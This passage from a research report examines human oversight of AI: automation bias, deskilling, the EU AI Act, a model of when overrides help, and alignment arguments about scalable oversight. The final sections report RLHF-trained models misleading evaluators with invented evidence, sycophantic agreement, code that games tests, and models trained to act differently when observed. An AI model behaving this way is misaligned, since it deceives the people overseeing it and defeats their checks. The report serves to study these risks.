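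A high hit rate can hide this error. A nurse who overturned every mark would have a hit rate of 100%, but her false-alarm rate would also be 100%, and her review would do no more than automatically reversing the system's answers. Good oversight requires a hit rate clearly higher than the false-alarm rate.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) examined whether overseers make this distinction when an AI system discriminates. According to the EDPS's summary of the study, the JRC ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

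Automation bias alone does not explain this result, because distrusting both systems equally would also have led to it. In the experiments and the accompanying interviews and workshops, the JRC found that employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A hospital could have a similar problem if its managers want fewer patients marked urgent. The nurse would then have a reason to accept a "not urgent" mark even if she recognised it as wrong.

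### Do people lose the skill they need?

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying loss of skill because doctors can perform the same examination with or without AI. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI highlights suspicious spots on the screen. The AI appears to help while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

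But Zhou mainly discusses a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of how these doctors perform without the AI. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it for some colonoscopies but not for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

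As Zhou points out, the patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later group included more men, who had adenomas more often, and this makes the drop harder to explain by differences between patients. However, the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. The study gives some reason to worry about loss of skill, but three months at four centres is too little evidence to settle the question.

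A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed, which was not significantly different from the original rate.

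Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The trial had weaknesses, however. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. Individual results also varied, with six doctors getting worse, five getting better and two staying about the same.

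Even a temporary loss would matter for human oversight. A nurse who overrides the triage system is in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors, because she was using the system an hour earlier and has not had months to recover her old habits. The same is true of the staff who take over when the medical director switches the system off for the night.

### How developers oversee software agents

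Software developers have some of the most extensive experience overseeing language models that act on their own. Their tools, called software agents, can plan a task, write and run code, and change files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise these agents.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions that the agent must never take, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues say this may be because the tasks were small and quickly finished. Afterwards, the developers reviewed the result, which was the part of oversight they discussed most.

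The developers relied on shortcuts to review the agent's work. Many assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent more when they did not know the subject. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line and said the code "looked legit", but admitted he was "not a judge of Go".

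One developer had the time, the complete code and the power to reject it, but lacked the knowledge to tell good code from bad. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. A second agent, like a second human reviewer, adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and two models trained on similar data may well share some.

One developer instead approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. The shortcuts are not necessarily careless, since a good set of tests can find errors that a tired reader would miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

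The interviews show how developers say they work, but they don't measure how many errors developers miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 had some experience with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. Longer tasks would probably also be harder to oversee, since small tasks made it easier for these developers to go without monitoring.

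### Do the usual remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the system can be wrong, but this seems to do little by itself. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review written for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. After a warning, the nurse knows that some marks are wrong but not which ones, and after two hundred marks she may have stopped thinking about the warning.

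The EDPS recommends training overseers on cases in which the system failed, and cites research that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. For example, a triage nurse might review twenty old cases in which the system missed a heart attack in a woman with back pain. The nurse would then know to look for that pattern, but would be no better prepared for failures that nobody had discovered yet.

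The EDPS also describes a way to continue this training at work. Software for X-ray baggage screening inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Seeing threats more often gives screeners more reason to stay alert, and the system's operator learns what share they catch. A hospital could similarly insert invented patients with wrong marks, provided they never took a real patient's place in the queue. But these tests would have the same limit as the training, because people can plant only errors they know about.

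Explanations help people reject wrong AI advice in some studies but not in others. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol et al., 2023) notes that medical professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information with which to question them, which suggests that more information should help. The EDPS cites research in which explanations did reduce reliance on wrong advice, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation simple and the participants had an incentive to get it right. But it also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation.

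An explanation helps most when it gives the nurse something she can check. If the explanation is "not urgent because the pulse is normal", she can take the pulse again and catch the mistake if it is 140. "Not urgent because the pattern of symptoms is low-risk" mostly repeats the "not urgent" mark in a more convincing form.

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the system's. According to the EDPS, some radiology departments encourage this, and it can reduce automation bias. It directly addresses the attention problem, since the nurse must look at the patient to answer. The hospital also gets a record of her judgement before and after she sees the mark, so it can check how often she gave up a correct answer. But she may be more reluctant to change an answer she has written down, even when the system is right. And if she assesses every patient herself first,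 the system saves her little time. The EDPS suggests recording a prior judgement for tasks that are not time-sensitive, which excludes much of emergency triage. A hospital could still do it for a sample of patients.

Dratsch suggested a few other measures to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. Developers could show how probable each output is, teach users how the system reasons, and make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. His mammography experiment tested none of these.

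None of this helps much if the organisation discourages people from intervening. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and unclear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

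Auditors can look for this kind of failure in the records, but they can't identify it from agreement rates alone. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have accepted recommendations without evaluating them, or the recommendations may have been right in 95% of cases and the officers corrected the rest. To find out, the auditors would need to know which recommendations were wrong.

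### Is awareness of the bias enough?

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act relies on awareness, which is probably the weakest of these remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise it for going no further and see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify. A provider could then add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and consider the duty met.

They also object that Article 14 places the duty only on the provider, which controls the software, the screen and the instructions. The hospital controls how many patients each nurse sees, how long her shift lasts and whether her manager supports her when she overrides a mark. All of these can affect automation bias, but Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, does not mention it.

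Laux and Ruschemeier try to solve both problems by interpreting the law. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think the provider must take measures that make the bias less likely. Article 26 requires competent, trained and well-supported overseers, so they think the hospital should also have to address the causes it controls. This reading fits the purpose of the law, but a provider facing a fine would point out that legislators wrote "remain aware" rather than "avoid". It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

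Enforcement would be difficult under either interpretation, because a single decision rarely shows whether someone relied on the system too much. If the nurse accepted one wrong mark, she may have examined the patient carefully and made the same mistake as the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to depend on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, such as the time stamps on decisions. If a nurse accepted 400 marks in a row at two-second intervals, an expert could testify that she was hardly reading them.

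People sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the best group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the selection counts as unfair. An overseer may still consider it fair because the difference is one person. The provider's threshold does not bind her, because she has to protect the applicants' rights under EU anti-discrimination law, which courts have mostly applied by looking at context rather than statistics. Such disagreement makes it hard to prove that an overseer deferred to a wrong output.

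The focus on automation bias may also push people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that Article 14 warns about accepting bad advice but not about this opposite error. A provider might therefore design its screen to encourage overrides, which would look good under Article 14(4)(b) while the extra mistakes harmed the hospital and its patients. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this harm to protect human autonomy.

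They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. A standard could also include a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best method, but they doubt that legislators and standards bodies would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. The 2026 draft standard has a clause on testing, which suggests that its drafters are at least considering such a requirement.

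Data protection law is stricter than the AI Act about what counts as human involvement in a decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person formally had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet its duties under the AI Act and still be making an automated decision under data protection law.

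### Should governments stop relying on human oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

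The EDPS concedes much of this in a paper that mostly lists mistaken assumptions about oversight. One is that a human can make up for a bad system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to notice these errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system confidently.

But the EDPS thinks that better design can make oversight worthwhile. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), it says that overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge an output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. In most of its examples of failure, the overseers lacked at least one of these. The Polish advisers had little freedom to overrule the algorithm, and the staff who checked automated debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked to targets that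 rewarded volume over accuracy. Because these people worked under poor conditions, their failures are not strong evidence about how well people can oversee AI under better ones.

This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abandon human oversight. It is less convincing as a defence of existing policies, because most of the evidence for better design concerns one measure at a time, and some of the measures conflict. Judging each patient before seeing the AI's advice takes time that a busy department doesn't have, and explanations meant to reduce reliance on the AI can increase it. The EDPS also asks for expertise, but even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong.

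In practice, Green and the EDPS are closer than they first appear. The EDPS presents a proposal by Laux (2023) that would require organisations to justify using an automated system in a detailed report and disclose how well their human oversight performs in tests. Before using the triage system on patients, the hospital could give its nurses several hundred old cases with known outcomes, some of them with wrong marks attached, and measure the nurses' hit rates and false-alarm rates.

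## When does a human override help, and when does it harm?

Once a hospital has measured its nurses' hit rates and false-alarm rates, it can calculate whether their overrides make the triage marks more accurate. The result also depends on the system's own accuracy, so a nurse who improves a mediocre system can make an excellent one worse, even if she works just as carefully with both.

### A simple model

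The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. The triage system is right with probability *a*. The nurse overturns a share *d* of its wrong marks (her hit rate) and a share *f* of its right ones (her false-alarm rate). Since there are only two possible marks, every override either corrects a wrong mark or makes a right one wrong.

The final mark is right if the system was right and the nurse left its mark alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or if the system was wrong and she overturned its mark, which has probability (1 − *a*)*d*. Accuracy with the nurse is therefore:

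*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without her, accuracy is *a*. Her overrides help only if she fixes more marks than she spoils, so (1 − *a*)*d* must be greater than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct marks the system makes for each wrong one. It is 9 for a system that is 90% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. To break even, a nurse checking the second system must be 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong mark as a correct one. This means overrides help only if more than half of them are correct.

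The table applies the formula to 1,000 triage decisions by three different nurses.

| Nurse | System's accuracy | Errors fixed | Right marks spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05) | 90% | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Active | 99% | 6 | 49.5 | 94.65% |
| Deferential (*d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.01) | 90% | 30 | 9 | 92.1% |
| Deferential | 99% | 3 | 9.9 | 98.31% |
| Guessing (*d* = *f* = 0.05) | 90% | 5 | 45 | 86.0% |
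| Guessing | 99% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 94.1% |

The active nurse's overrides help only when the system's accuracy is below her break-even point of about 92.3%. Above that, they do harm. Her skill is the same, but she has far fewer errors to fix and slightly more chances to overturn a correct mark.

The guessing nurse cannot tell right marks from wrong ones, so she overturns 5% of each. Her overrides reduce accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time, and the more often she overrides, the more accuracy falls.

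Triage systems today probably fall in the range where overrides help. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* reports that ChatGPT agreed with emergency physicians in 85.61% of cases. If the physicians were always right and the decision had only two possible answers, the system would make about six correct decisions for each wrong one. The active nurse's ratio of 12 and the deferential nurse's ratio of 30 are both well above that.

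### When deference is rational

The deferential nurse's patients get more accurate marks than the active nurse's do, whether the system is 90% or 99% accurate. This is true even though she accepts 70% of the system's wrong marks, which looks like severe automation bias. Her break-even point is also higher, at about 96.8%. The active nurse does better only if the system's accuracy is below about 88%.

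A nurse who knows that the system is right 99% of the time, but can't tell which marks are wrong, should accept every mark, and will therefore accept every error. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that people can improve on their unaided performance by always following a more accurate AI. This raises the question of why a human should be involved at all, except for ethical or legal reasons.

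A hospital can't tell from accepted marks alone whether a nurse defers for this reason or never looks at her patients. It could try to find out by testing both kinds of nurse on old cases, after deliberately making more of the marks wrong and telling the nurses it has done so. The nurse who defers for good reasons should start to override more often, while the one who isn't looking will have little basis for doing so.

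### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far, every wrong mark has counted equally. At 99% accuracy, the active nurse fixes 6 errors and spoils 49.5 right marks, so her overrides are still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 8.25 times as much harm as a spoiled right mark. For the deferential nurse, the threshold is 3.3 times.

A wrong mark does the patient the same harm whoever made it, so the average harm per mistake can differ only if the nurse and the system tend to make different kinds of mistake. The system's errors might mostly be sick people marked not urgent, and the nurse's mostly healthy people moved up the queue. Missing a heart attack could easily be more than 8.25 times as bad as seeing a sprained ankle too soon. But if the nurse also moves sick people down the queue, those mistakes are as dangerous as the system's.

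The hospital could therefore let her move patients up on her own judgement but require a second opinion before she moves anyone down. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* uses a similar one-way rule when it models decisions that include emergency triage. Some of the simulated clinicians accept the AI's prediction only when it indicates that the patient is worse off than they had thought.

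Moving more patients up also makes the urgent queue longer. If 150 of 1,000 patients are normally urgent, adding another 50 would lengthen the queue by a third, and patients having heart attacks would wait longer for a doctor.

### What 106 experiments found

The largest test of this reasoning so far is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. The meta-analysis expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

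On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks in the meta-analysis illustrate the difference well because the same researchers ran both, using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. In the other, they classified pictures of birds and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

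At 73% accuracy, the break-even ratio of *d* to *f* is 2.7. The participants' ratio must have been below that for hotel reviews and above it for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI, which fits both examples.

The average loss does not apply to every arrangement, and results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance. Most experiments also involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as triage does, and losses were concentrated there. When people had to create something, such as a text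 or an image, the average gain was small and not statistically significant.

These experiments mostly predate current language models. A follow-up by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Dividing the work between the human and the AI was associated with better results. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

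### Doctors working with models that outperform them

In medicine, the best-known result comes from a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained only a small part of its advantage.

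Better design can recover much of this loss. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians the same written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% if they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, although the abstract gives 90%.

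The differences between the AI alone and the clinicians using it were not statistically significant. But the trial was designed to detect a 10-point gap between the two ways of using AI, so it could easily have missed a real gap of two to five points. It gives no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 also did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone in a separate trial on treatment rather than diagnosis.

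An experiment with dermatologists lets us estimate the hit rate and false-alarm rate from real decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

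The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When it was wrong, the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, so *d* was about 0.34. When it was right, they gave a wrong answer in 67 of 644, so *f* was about 0.10. The ratio *d*/*f* was just over 3, but with a system that accurate, overriding helps only if the ratio is above 7. The physicians were clearly not guessing, and most of them benefited from the model, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

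Experts may find it especially hard to defer to AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), an image-recognition system was right 95.0% of the time on the main diagnosis from ear images. Without AI, otology professors were the most accurate group at 78.7%, while senior residents scored 65.0%. With AI, the senior residents reached 93.8% and the professors 89.7%.

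This is probably because the professors accepted the AI's answer less often than the senior residents did (66% versus 84% of the time) when their first diagnosis differed from it. Across all the clinicians, those who rejected the AI's answer were right only 31.7% of the time. The study may somewhat overstate the AI's accuracy, because the same two specialists labelled both the training and test images, and the researchers left out every image on which the two disagreed.

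In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used evidence like this to argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having people correct its errors is likely to make care worse (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, disagreed. He said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

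Emanuel and his co-authors are right about the average result in experiments so far. They also acknowledge that most of the evidence on AI's performance comes from simulations, and Medical Economics notes that two of them have business interests in medical AI. Experiments that use written cases and still images give the doctor and the AI the same information, and leave out what a doctor could learn by examining a patient with chest pain and asking another question.

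### What the nurse knows and the system doesn't

An overseer who is a much worse judge overall can still help if she has information the system lacks. Suppose the triage system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. Its only input is what the front desk types in, which doesn't include that a patient is grey and sweating. The nurse overrides a decision only when she notices something like this. She corrects 4 of the 10 errors and wrongly changes 2 of the 990 correct decisions, so the total falls from 10 errors to 8.

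Her hit rate is only 40%, lower than the active nurse's, but her ratio of *d* to *f* is 198, twice what she needs, so her overrides raise accuracy to 99.2%. She might have been right only 85% of the time if she had marked all 1,000 patients alone, but her overrides help as long as she is right in the few cases where she disagrees with the system.

People can also improve on a system's accuracy without having information it lacks, if their mistakes differ from the system's. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, researchers averaged an AI's probability that a scan was abnormal with a senior clinician's confidence. The AI alone was 97% accurate, the senior clinicians 96.8%, and the average of the two 98.1%, although the AI's figure covers several datasets and the combined figure only one. The clinicians were nearly as accurate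 as the AI, and a formula made the final decision, so they could not overrule the AI when they were less sure.

This kind of advantage can disappear. In chess, where both sides see the whole board, a computer beat the world champion in 1997. By 2017, according to Medical Economics, AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers.

Another way to restore the benefit is to send the nurse only the marks most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 99% accurate system flags 50 marks as uncertain, and 8 of its 10 errors are among them, so it is only 84% accurate within this group. If the active nurse reviews just those 50, she fixes 4.8 errors and spoils 2.1 correct marks, for a net gain of 2.7 correct marks, compared with a net loss of 43.5 if she reviews everything.

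How well human review works depends on whether the system can recognise its own doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records, where each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital choosing between two triage systems would therefore also want to know how much human review each one needs.

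### What the model leaves out

Both *d* and *f* change with the situation, though the formula treats them as fixed. For example, the nurse's hit rate may fall as errors become rarer. How the system presents its answers also matters. In the dermatology experiment, physicians whose first answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 cases when the model gave a wrong answer that its sources seemed not to support. When at least one source did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

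The system's accuracy can depend on the overseer too. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but it did not seem to do so. When the clinician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a nurse types her own impression into the triage system, it may agree largely because it is repeating what she wrote.

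Many decisions also have more than two possible answers, so a doctor can be sure that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes setups where a person can only let a process continue or halt it from setups where the person supplies the answer. It points out that correcting an output requires the person to be as capable as the machine at the task, while halting the process may only require recognising an error. In triage, the nurse could ask a doctor to see the patient instead of changing the mark herself. That takes up a doctor's time, but a mistaken request does less harm than a mistaken override.

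Finally, accuracy can change suddenly. A software update or an outbreak of a new disease could cut the triage system's accuracy from 99% to 60% for a month. The active nurse would then fix 240 errors per 1,000 patients and make 30 correct marks wrong, a net gain of 210, compared with her net loss of 43.5 in a normal month. On these numbers, letting her override freely all year helps overall only if the system fails this badly in more than about one month in six. It would be better to monitor the system for signs of failure and give her more freedom to override when they appear, if someone can notice them in time.

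## Why do alignment researchers expect direct human oversight to fail?

Alignment researchers worry about tasks where nobody has a record of which answers turned out to be wrong, and where the best available judge knows less than the system that gave the answer. A hospital can calculate its nurses' hit rates only because it can check their judgments against what later happened to the patients. On the tasks that worry them, researchers expect human approval to be a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and they expect training on that approval to make it even less reliable.

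### The argument in four steps

Suppose a company builds a triage chatbot that writes a paragraph of reasons for each mark. During training, nurses read sample answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they approve. This is a simple form of RLHF. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The company relies on the nurses' judgement to train and supervise the chatbot, because it has no other measure of quality for most answers.
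2. On cases beyond their competence, the nurses make mistakes that follow a pattern.
3. Training favours whatever the nurses approve. Where the answer that looks right differs from the one that is right, it favours the one that looks right.
4. Approval therefore stops being evidence that an answer is right.

The pattern in the nurses' mistakes matters a great deal. If they approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are random, the chatbot earns the most approval by being right. But if they approve 95% of wrong answers that confidently cite a normal blood pressure, the chatbot earns more approval by writing such answers than by being right.

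*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. When the researchers optimised a model to satisfy predicted human preferences, it sometimes agreed with the user instead of being truthful.

A formula from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how approval and quality can move in opposite directions. If evaluators accept a share *p* of all outputs, and a share *q* of the accepted outputs is wrong, then the share that is both accepted and right is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose the nurses at first approve 60% of the chatbot's answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are approved and right. After the chatbot is trained further, they approve 80%, but 40% of those are wrong, so the share that is approved and right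 falls to 48%. A manager who sees only the approval rate would think the chatbot had improved.

Approval also gives the manager weaker evidence that an answer is right. If half of the answers are right, and nurses approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 75% chance of being right. If training then makes the wrong answers so convincing that nurses approve 90% of those too, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for an answer no nurse has reviewed.

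The same problem arises when the emergency department uses the chatbot. The nurse on duty has much the same knowledge as the nurses who rated the sample answers, so the wrong answers that remain after training are, in effect, ones that people like her have already failed to catch.

The argument that direct human oversight will fail requires two conditions. Evaluators must be unable to tell which answers are wrong, whether by checking the work or by waiting for results, and being convincing must be easier for a model to learn than being right. Most of the disagreement is about how often these conditions hold.

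### From costly feedback to superhuman systems

Researchers first described the problem mostly as one of limited human attention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined an office cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. A person can easily tell the two apart but doesn't want to be asked about every object. They named this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) summarises the task as using limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training.

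Two papers from 2018 focused on the limits of the evaluator's ability rather than the evaluator's time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed out that training on human judgement fails if a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, were more hopeful. They assumed that for many tasks, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and proposed giving people AI help to evaluate the rest. Both papers assumed that some important tasks are beyond human evaluation, but neither tested this on a system that was better than its evaluators.

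By 2022, language models had made the question more practical. Bodkin and colleagues report that Bowman and colleagues redefined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People would not be able to tell reliably whether the code was safe to run. This was still a forecast. No generally superhuman model existed to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues had to use a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

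A system may also behave differently when it can tell that people are observing it. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to do this.

Some researchers outside alignment also doubt human oversight. Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller published *Is Human Oversight to AI Systems Still Possible?* in the journal *New Biotechnology* in 2025. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that they argue modern AI needs nuanced oversight mechanisms, which are often underdeveloped or missing. This criticism is about what organisations have failed to build, so it leaves more room for improvement than the alignment researchers' argument does.

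### Does training for approval mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the experiment closest to the argument. They trained two fairly small language models further with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after that training. One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

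The evaluators had some competence but little time. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the programming task, ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. All earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

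Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct, and that the evaluators became worse at judging them. For the reading task, they used two versions of the reward, one based on human judgements of that task and one based on general preferences collected from chatbot users.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
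|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 59% to about 35%, which is worse than random guessing. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs.

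Wen and colleagues also looked at how the answers misled people. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics about the cost of journal publishing, was more believable. The programming model was trained with a reward based only on the two simplest tests for each problem. It wrote tangled programs that people could not follow but that passed every test the evaluators thought of.

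*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious faults in the training set-up behind this result, which appears to demonstrate the whole argument. When they ran the code for the reading task, the model chose the same option, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. They found that the code had cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward did not see the passage at all.

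Under those conditions, the reading model could hardly learn to be right, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages and replaced the original model with a newer one that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern did not return.

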